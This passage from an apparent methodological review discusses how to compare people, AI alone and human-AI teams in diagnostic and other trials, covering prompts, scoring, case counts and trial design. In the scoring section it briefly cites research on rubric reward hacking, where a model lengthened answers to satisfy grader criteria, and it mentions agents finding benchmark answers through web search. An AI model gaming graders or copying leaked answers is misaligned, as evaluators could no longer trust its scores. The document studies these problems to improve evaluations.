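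The measured benefit of AI depends partly on what resources the unassisted group had. In one study by McDuff and colleagues, AMIE users scored 18 points higher than internists with no resources, but only 7 points higher than internists who could search. In the nephrology trial, participants without AI had no other resources, as Bentegeac and colleagues point out. A search engine might have given them part of the 20 points that GPT-5 added.

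The results also depend on how answers are scored. If McDuff and colleagues had counted only the first diagnosis on each list, internists would have scored 24.3% with search and 25.2% with AMIE, and AMIE alone would have scored 29.2%. The benefit of giving internists AMIE would have fallen from 7 points to 1. A list of ten that includes the right disease helps a doctor decide what to test for, but it is much less than a diagnosis. Three of the trials used rubrics that give points for each supporting finding, which probably favour an AI that writes thorough answers to every question.

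The ranking could easily change because the trials used so few cases. In the rheumatology trial, the students scored 6 points higher than the model, but removing one case would put them about 9 points behind. The trials by Goh and colleagues and Everett and colleagues also used only five or six cases each, and running the AI on the same cases many times doesn't make up for that.

The trials also differed in how participants were prepared and how they received the advice. The smallest share, 11%, comes from the trial where physicians could use the chatbot however they liked. In the trials with larger shares, researchers often required participants to enter the whole case or showed them the AI's answer directly. The management trial is an exception, since its physicians had only basic instruction and gained most of the AI's uncertain lead. *The effect of medical explanations from large language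 models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, varied the format of the advice. Physicians gained 5.0 points from the model's standard answer and 2.5 from a list of possible diagnoses, but neither gain was clearly different from zero.

Training is a popular remedy, and one trial is encouraging. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* recruited 60 physicians in Pakistan who had training in AI. Bentegeac and colleagues quote its scores as 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without, a much larger gain than Goh and colleagues saw. However, all the physicians were trained and only access to the model was randomized, so the trial doesn't show how much they would have benefited from the model without training.

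The share of the AI's lead that doctors gained depended less on the choice of model than one might expect. Users of GPT-5, the newest model in any of these trials, gained about the same share as AMIE's users did, although the cases and measures were too different for a strict comparison. Better models may just increase the AI's lead over people. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult cases, against 15.9% for 20 internists on 302 of them. The second figure matches the score that McDuff and colleagues recorded for their 20 internists before they had any help, even from a search engine. No group of doctors used o3, so it is unknown how much of its 44-point lead they would have gained.

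## What is a fair AI-alone condition?

In the trials with doctors, the model usually had a complete written case and a prompt that researchers had refined. A busy doctor typing a quick question into the same model might have got a worse answer, and engineers who spent a few months improving the setup might have got a better one. "AI alone" can therefore mean at least three different conditions, each suited to a different research question.

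- A matched AI gets exactly what the person got: the same case, tools and instructions. Its score shows who does better with the same material.
- An engineered AI is the best system that skilled developers can build for the task, perhaps with tuned prompts, extra tools and several calls to the model for each case. Its score shows what an organization would get by automating the work.
- An ordinary-user AI answers whatever a typical person would have typed. Its score shows what people would get if they accepted the chatbot's answer every time.

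These scores can be far apart even when the underlying model is the same. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested models on difficult diagnostic cases. OpenAI's o3 was right in 78.6% of cases with a short, plain prompt, and in 85.5% when the researchers had it simulate several panels of doctors and then a further panel that chose the final answer. Weaker models gained more, and simulating a panel added 11 percentage points on average across models from several companies.

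Researchers can easily test one kind of AI and draw a conclusion that requires testing another. Suppose physicians using ordinary ChatGPT score lower than an engineered system working alone. A hospital considering automation should care about that gap, but it is poor evidence that the physicians used ChatGPT badly, because they didn't have the engineered system.

### ChatBench

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) shows how much the choice of AI-alone score can matter. The study used 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. Online workers answered some questions by themselves and others with a chatbot, which ran either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. They earned ten cents for each right answer. Workers had to send the chatbot at least one message but could otherwise use it as they liked. The study collected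 7,336 conversations.

Chang and colleagues then tested the models without users, collecting 50 answers per model and question. In letter-only scoring, the model had to reply with only A, B, C or D, as many leaderboards require. In free-text scoring, the model received the question and its options without further instructions, and GPT-4o extracted the answer from its free-form reply.

In *ChatBench*, the letter-only scores differed from the accuracy of people using the AI by 21 points on average, and the free-text scores by 10. A model that can only answer with a letter can't write out its working, which is a serious handicap in mathematics. GPT-4o scored 48% on high school mathematics on one leaderboard that scores letters, and the letter-only scores in *ChatBench* were roughly the same. When GPT-4o could answer in free text, it did well in mathematics, and people who used it did worse than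 it did alone. A researcher with only the letter-only scores could have concluded that users were improving on the AI.

Free-text scoring gives the AI the same question that the person saw, so it is a reasonable matched condition. It also measures what a user would get by pasting in the question, but users asked the question more or less as written, got an answer and submitted it in only 34% of conversations. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations that ended in a wrong answer on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly all 50 times by itself. GPT-4o had given the user the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. Users had often asked a related question that left out something important.

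The gap between the two models also shrank when people used them. GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama in the free-text test, but its users scored only 9 points higher than Llama's when they could go straight to the chatbot, and 5 points higher when they had to attempt each question first. Users missed some of GPT-4o's right answers because of how they asked, while Llama made more mistakes that they could catch. A company that chose between the models on their AI-alone scores would probably overestimate how much more the stronger one would help its staff.

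Chang and colleagues trained a language model to imitate their users so that they could estimate an ordinary-user score without recruiting more people. On new questions, the accuracy of its simulated chats with GPT-4o correlated at 0.63 with real users' accuracy, compared with 0.49 for free-text scoring. With Llama the improvement was smaller, from 0.61 to 0.65. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend simulated users for quick early tests but real participants before deployment, because simulations probably understate people's biases, fatigue and variety.

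### Who prepares the case?

Somebody has already questioned the patient, ordered the tests and chosen which findings to record before the AI sees a vignette. This makes the task easier for people too, but it probably helps the AI more, since a chatbot can't examine anyone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* objects that text-only studies make physicians compete on the AI's "home turf".

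Some evidence suggests that tidy inputs help models. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), models averaged 90% when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when a simulated user supplied it in pieces. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) report in *Found in Conversation* that even leading models still have this weakness, although extra training removed most of it in the small models they tested.

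Researchers can deal with the problem by making the AI collect the information itself, as Nori and colleagues did. They turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into conversations. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to commit to a diagnosis. Another language model, the "gatekeeper", holds the full case file and releases only what the doctor or AI asks for.

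In pilot runs, the gatekeeper replied "not available" when the file didn't contain a test result, but this revealed that the test wouldn't lead toward the diagnosis. The researchers had it invent a plausible result instead. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged 8 as possibly inappropriate and agreed that none gave away the diagnosis.

o3 still reached 78.6% under these conditions, so tidy inputs can't fully explain why AI does well on written cases. But the gatekeeper answers more accurately than most patients would, and in clinical language. The study also included no healthy patients, so it couldn't measure how often the AI would diagnose a disease in someone who didn't have one.

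In an AI-alone condition, people sometimes do part of the work without it being counted. In *Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis*, a study of emergency patients, one researcher entered every case into the models, and the team converted the records into a uniform prompt. Somebody might also rerun a garbled reply or pick the clearest of several. This favours the AI because the person's skill improves its score but their time isn't counted, even if a doctor spends ten minutes preparing each case. Researchers should automate these steps or record each intervention and how long it took.

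### Prompts, settings and tools

Refining a prompt on the test cases favours the AI, because the wording may suit only those cases. Goh and colleagues developed the prompt for their management trial by pasting in the management cases and their questions, so the wording may have suited those cases in particular. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* describes the usual remedy, refining prompts on cases left out of the evaluation. Nori and colleagues kept their 56 most recent cases hidden from the development team until they had settled the design, and their system did about as well on those as on the others.

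*Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) suggests that tuning the prompt matters most in small studies. The models answered each question 100 times, and changes such as politer wording made a significant difference to individual questions, but the differences almost cancelled out over the whole set. They have little chance to cancel out in a trial with five or six vignettes. But a careless prompt will understate what an engineered AI can do, so researchers who want to measure that should write the prompt carefully.

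Using different AIs in the AI-alone and human-with-AI conditions can bias the comparison in either direction. If participants use last year's model and the AI-alone condition uses this year's, the AI will look better than the tool participants had. If participants use a finished product and researchers test only the underlying model, the AI will look worse than that tool. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 did better inside ChatGPT for Clinicians than by itself on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of clinical tasks.

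A fair comparison uses the same model version and settings in both conditions. Chang and colleagues even matched the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's replies vary at random. They used 0.7 because their participants' chatbot did, although benchmarks often use 0. In *Human Tool* (2026), both conditions used the same model, settings, memory, tools and limits on time and turns, and the only difference was whether the system could ask a person for help.

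Giving web search to only one side favours that side. Search can also expose the AI to the test itself. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels: pages that reveal which benchmark a question comes from, pages that contain the question or its particular context, and pages that contain both the question and the answer, so that the AI only has to copy. Researchers can block sites that publish the cases and check the log of pages the AI opened.

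The model's training data may also include the cases, which again favours the AI. Unpublished cases are the best protection against this. If none are available, researchers can use cases that appeared after the model's training ended, as most of the 56 hidden cases in the Microsoft study did.

### Scoring the answers

Rubrics that deduct nothing for wrong answers, like the one in the management trial, favour the AI because it writes at length. In that trial, each extra 100 characters was associated with about 0.3 more points, according to *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that as a model's answers nearly tripled in length during training, it met more of the criteria that required something to be present, but length had almost no relationship with its success on criteria that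 required something to be absent.

Long answers aren't always padded, however. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, apparently because they covered more of the criteria. But one family of models wrote more than twice as much as another and had almost the same average score (0.868 against 0.875).

It is hard to correct scores fairly for answer length. HealthBench Professional deducts about 3 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000. But in *MDIA*'s (2026) tests on that benchmark, answers shorter than 2,000 characters scored worst because they left out facts that earned points. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports scores both with and without a length adjustment, which seems the most honest solution. Researchers could also deduct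 points for wrong statements and give people and the AI the same word limit.

A model may answer the same question differently each time, so the AI's score also depends on how researchers combine its runs. Suppose it answers a yes-or-no question three times and its errors are independent across runs.

| Chance of being right on each run | Average of the three runs | Majority vote | At least one run right |
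|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 97% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 78% |

The average score across runs is the right figure for a user who asks once and accepts the reply. A majority vote is fair for an engineered AI if the deployed system would also vote, but it lowers a model's score on questions it usually gets wrong. Counting a question as correct when any run is right greatly favours the AI, because nobody could pick out the right run without knowing the answer. The Microsoft study avoided this problem because its final simulated panel chose without seeing the answer. The researchers also charged the system for every test that any panel ordered.

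Dropping failed runs has a similar effect. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), in which the task is to build an AI agent for a simulated business user, compares people with the average of three successful attempts by the AI. If the AI also had unsuccessful attempts, that average is too high.

Researchers also need a rule for handling refusals and unreadable replies. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) reports that one method of questioning a model left 29 of 1,140 answers without a score. Excluding them raised accuracy from 83.0% to 85.2%, a change as large as the effect of GPT-4 on physicians in the 2023 diagnostic trial. Whether to forbid refusals depends on which AI-alone score the researchers want. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, the researchers first asked four chatbots questions phrased as a patient might ask them and counted how often the chatbots failed to give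 a number. They then told the chatbots that they had to give one, as a more experienced user might.

An ordinary-user score should count a refusal as a failure, because the user leaves without an answer. Cases that people don't finish should count as failures too. Goh and colleagues left unfinished cases out of the main analysis of their diagnostic trial, then found that including them didn't change the result.

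Graders who recognise a chatbot's style might mark the text down out of distrust or up because it sounds fluent, so the direction of this bias is hard to predict. *Confidence without consensus?* reviews studies in which reviewers tried to spot AI-written research abstracts and other texts, with results ranging from no better than chance to fairly good. In one early study, the main clues were vague and formulaic phrasing.

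*Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* converted every answer to plain text to hide the layout, gave each model a code and shuffled the order. Researchers can also test the blinding by asking graders to guess the source. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists guessed whether diagnostic material came from an AI or a junior colleague. They were right 27% of the time, wrong 25% of the time and unsure the rest of the time, so the blinding worked. Chatbot prose is probably harder to disguise than this material.

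### Fairness to the people

The Microsoft study reports that its physicians were right in 19.9% of cases, about a quarter of the AI's score. The 21 physicians practised in the US or the UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists, but the cases covered every branch of medicine, and a generalist would normally send many of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues ask whether a whole hospital team might be a fairer comparison.

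They also told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. This was sensible because the published cases are online and some search engines show AI-written summaries. But doctors normally look things up, and searching clearly helped the internists in the trial by McDuff and colleagues. The physicians had no time limit but were asked to finish as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. These conditions probably lowered their scores.

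It is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 60 points, though, since even the best physician got only 41%. The AI's advantage also didn't come only from spending more on tests. With the plain prompt, o3 ordered far more tests than the physicians, at an average cost of $7,850 per case against their $2,963, but a version of the panel system with a budget reached 79.9% for about $2,400. Readers can check this because the study reported accuracy and cost together.

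Hicks and colleagues gave their physicians much better conditions, with unlimited time, web access and tasks matched to their specialties. The best AI system still outscored them, so a generous human-alone condition won't necessarily reverse the result.

Other studies make the opposite mistake by letting the "human" side use AI. *AppSci-Bench* let participants use Claude Code, a programming assistant, with Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as in the AI-alone condition. The AI did worse than the better of two human attempts on most tasks, but those attempts belong in an assisted condition, so the study can't show how well people would do without AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) acknowledges that some of its human scores may be too high for the same reason.

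The time limit can determine whether people or AI score higher. In *PaperBench* (2025), people and AI agents tried to replicate machine learning papers. OpenAI's o1 was ahead at first, but people overtook it after 24 hours, so a study would have favored the AI with an 8-hour limit and people with a 36-hour limit. Current models are much stronger than o1, so the crossover would come at a different point or not at all. Scoring the work at several points avoids having to choose a single limit.

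Pay can also matter. The physicians in the diagnostic trial received up to $200 for completing the study, whatever they scored, while the *ChatBench* participants earned a little more for each right answer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, warns that researchers can underestimate both people and models by not giving them enough time, suitable tools and good incentives. It requires reports to state at least how long participants had and what resources they could use.

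### A reporting checklist

A study with an AI-alone condition should report:

- whether the AI is matched, engineered or prompted as an ordinary user would prompt it, and which research question that score answers
- what the AI received for each case, who prepared it and how long that took
- the full prompt, and the cases on which the researchers refined it
- the model's version, settings and tools, beside those in the assisted condition
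- whether the cases or answers were public before the model's training ended, and how the researchers kept the AI from finding them online
- the answer format that people and the AI had to use
- the number of runs per case, how the researchers combined them, and any runs they discarded or repeated
- the number of refusals, unreadable replies and unfinished cases in each condition, and how they counted
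- the rubric, the average length of answers in each condition, and the scores with and without an adjustment for length
- what graders guessed about the source of each answer
- participants' expertise, pay, time limit, actual time spent and permitted tools, including any AI summaries in their search engine
- the cost per case in every condition, including staff time

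## How should a three-arm study be designed and analysed?

Researchers also have to decide who works on which cases. In a parallel-group trial, they randomly assign each participant to work either alone or with AI, and the AI answers every case by itself. The 2023 diagnostic trial with GPT-4 used this design. What participants learn in one condition can't affect their work in the other, but two groups of 25 doctors may differ in skill by chance.

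In a crossover trial, each participant works in both conditions, in random order, so researchers can compare each person's results across the two. *How do Copilot Suggestions Impact Developers' Frustration and Productivity?* (2025) describes a crossover trial of the automatic suggestions made by Copilot, a programming assistant. Each developer does one task with suggestions and a different task without them. Four groups cover every combination of task and order, so each task is done both with and without suggestions.

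That arrangement also pairs the cases, meaning the same cases go through every condition. A parallel-group trial can do this too if both groups and the AI work on the same cases.

### What pairing gains

Suppose each condition in the invented trial had its own 100 cases. The assisted group might by chance have got harder cases than the AI, so the 10-point gap between them would have a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the truth due to chance alone) of 5.3 points. The 95% confidence interval would run from the assisted group being 20.3 points behind the AI to 0.3 points ahead, so the trial would not quite establish that the AI was better.

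If both conditions share the same cases, an easy batch helps both equally, and only the cases where their results differ affect the gap. Take the earlier possibility that people corrected 4 of the AI's mistakes and rejected 14 of its right answers. The standard error falls to 4.1 points, and the interval runs from 18.1 to 1.9 points behind. The scores and the number of cases are the same as before, but the evidence is now fairly clear. (Both calculations allow for luck in the choice of cases but not in the choice of people.)

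### What order effects cost

People learn, tire and remember, so their second session differs from their first whatever tools they have. Randomizing the order of the conditions spreads these changes evenly across them. It doesn't remove carryover, which happens when using the AI in one session changes how someone works in the next. For example, a developer who learns a technique from the AI still knows it in a later session without the AI, which raises the unassisted scores and makes the AI look less helpful than it is.

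*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that new cases stop people from repeating remembered answers, but not from using strategies they learned with the AI. A break between sessions helps people forget, though the 15 minutes in the Copilot design are probably too short.

More participants drop out when the break between sessions is longer. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 68 people enrolled for two sessions 28 days apart, one with AI and one without, and 17 missed the second. The analysis of the remaining 51 found no detectable carryover, but a sample of that size could easily miss a moderate amount. If carryover looks serious, researchers can analyse only the first session, which leaves them with a parallel-group trial and half the data.

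### Few cases, many runs

The participants and cases in a trial are samples, and the researchers could have chosen others. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) gives this as the reason to treat both as random effects, which are the parts of a statistical model that estimate how much people or cases vary. The model then widens the confidence interval to allow for the different people and cases that another study would have used.

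A doctor's score on a case might depend on the condition, the doctor's skill, the difficulty of the case, how much the AI helps that doctor, how much it helps with that case, and luck. Skill and difficulty cancel out if the same doctors see the same cases in each condition, but differences in how much the AI helps do not. An analysis that ignores how much the AI's help varies between cases can show only that other doctors would probably get similar results on the same cases.

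Recruiting more people doesn't fully make up for having too few items. *Power contours* (2019) explains that when every participant sees the same items, the number of items and the variation between them limit a study's power (its chance of detecting a real effect), even with infinitely many participants. *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power* (2024) gives an example from online experiments on word production. For one effect, 45 participants and 90 items gave a power above 80%, but with 20 items power stayed below 60% even with 96 participants.

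The same limit applies to the AI. Suppose its average score has a standard deviation of 15 points across cases, and its score on any one case has a standard deviation of 10 points across runs.

| Cases | Runs per case | Total answers | Standard error of the AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 6.6 points |
| 6 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 6.1 points |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 2.3 points |

A thousand runs measure almost exactly how the AI does on those six cases, but they say very little about the seventh.

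### Testing both gains

Strong complementarity requires two gains, one over people and one over the AI. For each one, Khosravi and Huo calculate a lower confidence bound:

lower bound = estimated gain − 1.645 × standard error

If the true gain were zero, this bound would be above zero by chance only 5% of the time. Khosravi and Huo conclude that the team beats both alternatives only if both bounds are above zero. Researchers can also require a larger gain, such as 2 points over the AI, to justify the cost of staff.

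Researchers who run several tests usually need a stricter threshold for each, because any one of them might pass by luck. Someone who tests 20 useless drugs at the 5% level should expect one to look effective. Testing whether the team beats both people alone and the AI alone needs no such correction, because both comparisons must pass. If the team doesn't really beat the AI, researchers can wrongly declare success only if that comparison passes by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time.

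This reasoning applies to the two comparisons for a single way of working. Researchers who test several ways of working and report any that passes need to correct for the number of tests. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared three ways of combining people and AI against both baselines. It used the Holm correction, a standard method that sets stricter thresholds when there are more tests, and random-effects models to compare the conditions.

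Reporting the team's gains over humans alone and over AI alone separately avoids a bias against the team. The bias arises when a study reports only the gain over whichever baseline scored higher in the trial, because picking the higher score tends to pick one that chance has raised. Suppose that people and the AI both have a true score of 80, and that the trial measures each with an independent standard error of 4 points. The higher of the two measured scores will average about 82.3, so a team with a true score of 82 would on average appear slightly worse than the higher-scoring baseline, even though it is better than both. The bias is largest when the baselines are equal and almost disappears when they are as far apart as 70 and 88.

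Baek and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their stock-ordering experiment. The human-AI team's average score was 0.534 and the better baseline's was 0.484, a gain of about 10%. Any bias from choosing the better baseline would have made the gain look smaller. The researchers calculated the *p*-value (0.0001) by resampling participants while keeping the same three ordering scenarios, so it doesn't show that the team would also outperform the better baseline in other scenarios.

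### How many tasks?

Khosravi and Huo also derive the number of tasks that is enough to test both gains:

*n* ≥ (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × the larger of σ²/(Δ − δ)² for the two comparisons

Here Δ is the true gain over a baseline, δ is the gain the researchers require, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the team's result and the baseline's on the same task. The value of *z*₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level, and *z*₂ depends on the power. For an 80% chance that both tests pass, each test may miss a real gain at most 10% of the time, so *z*₂ is 1.282.

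Suppose the team's true gain is 0.10 over people and 0.03 over the AI, σ is 0.5 for both, and any gain is enough (δ = 0). The first factor in the formula is 2.927², or about 8.56.

| Comparison | True gain | σ²/Δ² | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team against people | 0.10 | 25 | about 214 |
| Team against AI | 0.03 | 278 | about 2,380 |

The study needs about 2,380 tasks, 11 times as many as a trial that just compared the team with people alone. A trial that small would have very little chance of detecting strong complementarity, even though the team has it.

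The formula gives slightly more tasks than necessary in a lopsided case like this one. With about 2,000 tasks, the test for a gain over people is almost certain to succeed, so the comparison with the AI needs only 80% power instead of 90%, which takes about 1,720 tasks. The number falls further if the team and the AI often agree. On yes-or-no tasks, a σ of 0.5 means that their results differ on about a quarter of the tasks. If they differed on only a tenth, about 940 tasks would be enough.

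*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new causal claims, which would raise the required number of tasks from 2,380 to about 4,130 if applied to these one-sided tests. The formula counts independent tasks, so fifty doctors working through the same six vignettes would count as far fewer than 300.

### Choosing which tasks to replay

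An organization that already uses a human-AI team sees only the team's results. To find out how the human or the AI would have done alone, it has to replay some tasks, either with a person who works unaided and hasn't seen the team's result, or with the AI alone. A replay might take an engineer an hour, so the organization can't replay every task.

Khosravi and Huo propose a rule for choosing. It starts with a pilot, a small separate set of tasks that go through all three conditions. The rule then gives every other task two probabilities of a replay, one for the person alone and one for the AI alone. Each probability is

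*q* = √(λ*s* / (η*d*²*c*))

- *s* measures how badly the pilot data predict the baseline's result on this kind of task. Replays are most useful where the result is hard to guess.
- *c* is the cost of the replay.
- *d* is roughly how far the team's estimated gain over the baseline exceeds the required gain. A narrow margin needs more evidence.
- λ moves money towards the harder of the two comparisons, and η scales all the probabilities to fit the budget.

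Because of the square root, a task that costs four times as much to replay gets half the probability. The rule keeps every probability between a small minimum and 1. Under this rule, if running the AI is free, the study runs it on every task and spends the whole budget on people.

The organization then estimates the gain on every task, including those it didn't replay. Suppose the team succeeded on a task and an unaided person's chance of success, predicted from pilot data, is 60%. The provisional gain is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Suppose also that the probability of a replay is 0.2 and that an unaided person would have succeeded, so the true gain is 0. A replay would show that the prediction was 0.4 too low. Since only one such task in five is replayed, this correction is multiplied by five, and the estimate becomes 0.4 − 5 × 0.4 = −1.6. Without a replay, it stays at 0.4. The average is 0.2 × (−1.6)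 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0, which equals the true gain. Poor predictions make the estimate noisier, but they don't bias it.

Khosravi and Huo tested the rule in simulations with 3,000 tasks. When one comparison was much harder than the other, using the rule led to the correct conclusion, that the team beat both baselines, in 77.1% of simulations. The figure was 65.1% for a standard method that considers cost and unpredictability but not how close each comparison is. When the two comparisons were about equally hard, the rule did worse than the standard method (39.1% against 44.4%). The rule is therefore most useful when one alternative is much stronger than the other, because the team's lead over the stronger one is then likely to be narrow. It also has little advantage when human replays cost ten times as much as AI replays.

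### When the AI can't decide real cases

Replays work only if someone can score the answer. This was difficult in the Dane County bail trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues, where, if a judge required cash, no one could observe how the person would have behaved after release on a signature. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions under study determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

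The judge can err by releasing someone who then commits a crime, or by demanding cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Nobody can count errors of the second kind, but randomizing the advice still lets researchers compare how often the judge makes each error with and without it. Because chance decides which hearings include the advice, the share of arrestees who would stay out of trouble if released should be the same in both groups. Each of these people either gets a signature release or faces an unnecessary demand for cash. Suppose that out of every 100 arrestees, 60 get a signature release and stay out of trouble when the judge has the advice, compared with 57 when the judge doesn't. The advice must then have prevented 3 unnecessary demands for cash per 100 arrestees, whatever the total number of such demands.

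This reasoning doesn't work for the algorithm alone, because it never decided a case. The researchers could still calculate its recommendation for every hearing and compare it with the judge's decision. The longer version of Ben-Michael and colleagues' paper gives the counts.

| Judge's decision | Algorithm recommends signature | Algorithm recommends cash |
|---|---|---|
| Without the advice: signature | 510 | 195 |
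| Without the advice: cash | 89 | 149 |
| With the advice: signature | 543 | 162 |
| With the advice: cash | 70 | 173 |

In the 195 hearings where the judge released someone against the algorithm's unseen recommendation, we can tell from the person's later behaviour which of them was right. We can't tell in the 89 hearings where only the judge wanted cash bail. The judge was right in all 89 if everyone would have committed a crime after being released, and the algorithm was right in all 89 if no one would have. Each of these cases can therefore change the difference between their error counts by two, so the difference in error rates could lie anywhere in a range about 19 percentage points wide.

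The hearings with advice narrow this range. They involve the same mix of people, but the judge overrode a recommendation to release in only 70 of 948 hearings, so fewer outcomes are missing. That cuts the width to about 15 points or less, before allowing for sampling error. The method would give narrower ranges where people and the AI agree more often.

The trial data covered 1,891 first arrests. Seeing the algorithm's recommendations made the judge agree with them 5.6 points more often but did not significantly improve accuracy. The algorithm alone demanded cash unnecessarily more often than the judge did, yet it did not release significantly fewer people who went on to commit a crime.

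Whether the judge was better than the algorithm overall depends on how bad each type of error is. For new crimes of any kind, the data clearly favoured the judge only if an unnecessary demand for cash is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime. For violent crimes, the threshold was 0.35. The data did not clearly favour the algorithm at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

The researchers could also test an AI that had no part in the trial. They gave the language model Llama 3 the same information that the algorithm used and asked for a decision in each case. Like the algorithm, it demanded cash unnecessarily more often than the judge. But Llama 3 is an old model, and it got only a short list of facts while the judge held a hearing, so it was not a matched AI. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a later trial in Utah that allows a fairer test, because judges there decide from paper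 files and the researchers obtained the same files.

The Dane County results come from about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method, not as final findings. The method assumes that the advice affects people only through the judge's decision. If a judge told someone that an algorithm had classified them as dangerous, and this changed how they behaved, the comparison would no longer be valid.

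### Repeated use

The bail analysis also assumes that advice in one hearing doesn't change the judge's decisions in later ones. A judge who has seen hundreds of scores might start to assess cases as the algorithm does, even in hearings without it, which would hide some of the advice's effect. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) report in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that an earlier analysis of the bail trial found no evidence of this, but that the researchers acknowledged their test might have been too weak to detect it. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, used the trial's data to simulate judges who respond to repeated exposure in different ways, and showed how these responses can distort the estimated effect.

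Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure. They recommend estimating four separate effects. To see how these differ, suppose that after a month, people who have never had the AI score 70, people who get it for the first time that day score 80, people who have had it all month score 76, and people who had it all month but lose it that day score 67.

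- The immediate effect is the gain from getting the AI for the first time: 80 − 70 = +10.
- The habituation effect is the change that comes from using it repeatedly: 76 − 80 = −4.
- The global effect is the difference between always and never having it: 76 − 70 = +6.
- The skilling effect is the change in people's unaided work after using it: 67 − 70 = −3.

Reporting only the gain of 6 points would hide the fact that the benefit is fading and that people are getting worse without the AI. The gap between users and the AI alone can also change. If the AI scores 88 throughout, the gap is 8 points for first-time users and 12 for regular users.

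Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to estimate all four effects. Some people always have the AI, some never have it, some get it at staggered times, and others start with it and lose it at staggered times. A trial with five periods needs ten groups, so the design requires many participants.

The usual alternative, randomizing each decision separately, can misestimate the benefit of giving everyone the AI because each person gets a mixture of assisted and unassisted cases. Suppose the AI is right 88% of the time, half of the decisions come with its advice, and constant exposure would eventually make people 20 percentage points more likely to follow it. By Wang and Baiocchi's formula, a long trial would underestimate the benefit by about 7.6 points. If people instead learned to ignore the AI after seeing its mistakes, the trial would overestimate the benefit.

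In simulations where people increasingly followed the AI, the new design needed more than about 175 participants when this drift was strong, and more than about 3,700 when it was weak, to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomizing each decision. A researcher with few participants who wants only the global effect would do better to randomly assign each person to always or never have the AI.

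Wang and Baiocchi's analysis covers algorithms that give a single recommendation and don't change during the trial. Chatbots usually meet neither condition, so the four effects are harder to define for them. Colleagues may also influence one another's opinion of the AI. In that case, researchers may need to assign whole hospitals or offices to each arm, which leaves far fewer independent units than participants.

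## What have such comparisons found in other kinds of work?

Outside medicine, people with AI have sometimes outperformed both AI alone and people alone, as in the stock-ordering experiment by Baek and colleagues.

### Ordering stock

In a classroom, the 69 participants played a game in which they managed the stock of three fashion products. The sales figures came from the clothing chain H&M. In each period they read the product description, the date and recent sales, then chose how many units to order. Unsold units cost money to store, and running out meant losing sales. The score is the profit as a share of what a seller would earn by meeting all demand and never storing anything.

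One kind of advice came from a planning algorithm, which estimated demand from past sales and calculated an order with a standard formula. The other came from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which received the algorithm's suggestion, kept or changed it, and explained why. Each participant was to handle one product under each of the three conditions in this table that involve a person.

| Who places the orders | Score |
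|---|---|
| The algorithm | 0.376 |
| The language model, after seeing the algorithm's suggestion | 0.482 |
| The same model, with optional written guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| A person who sees only the algorithm's suggestion | 0.466 |
| A person who sees both suggestions | 0.534 |

The human-alone score of 0.466 therefore comes from people who already had the algorithm, which Baek and colleagues regard as the normal way of working. (The better baseline of 0.484 mentioned earlier is slightly above the model's 0.482 because they picked the higher baseline separately for each product.)

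People helped most visibly when the model missed something. Some orders for one product never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as stock on its way and so recommended ordering too little. The model didn't always detect the error, and participants tended to order more than the model suggested. With a blazer, they ordered less than it suggested in summer and more as autumn approached.

These corrections did not always help. Compared with the higher of each participant's own score and the AI's, the team's score was on average 0.022 higher for the product with lost orders, 0.012 lower for the blazer and 0.048 higher for the remaining product. Only the last difference was clearly distinguishable from zero.

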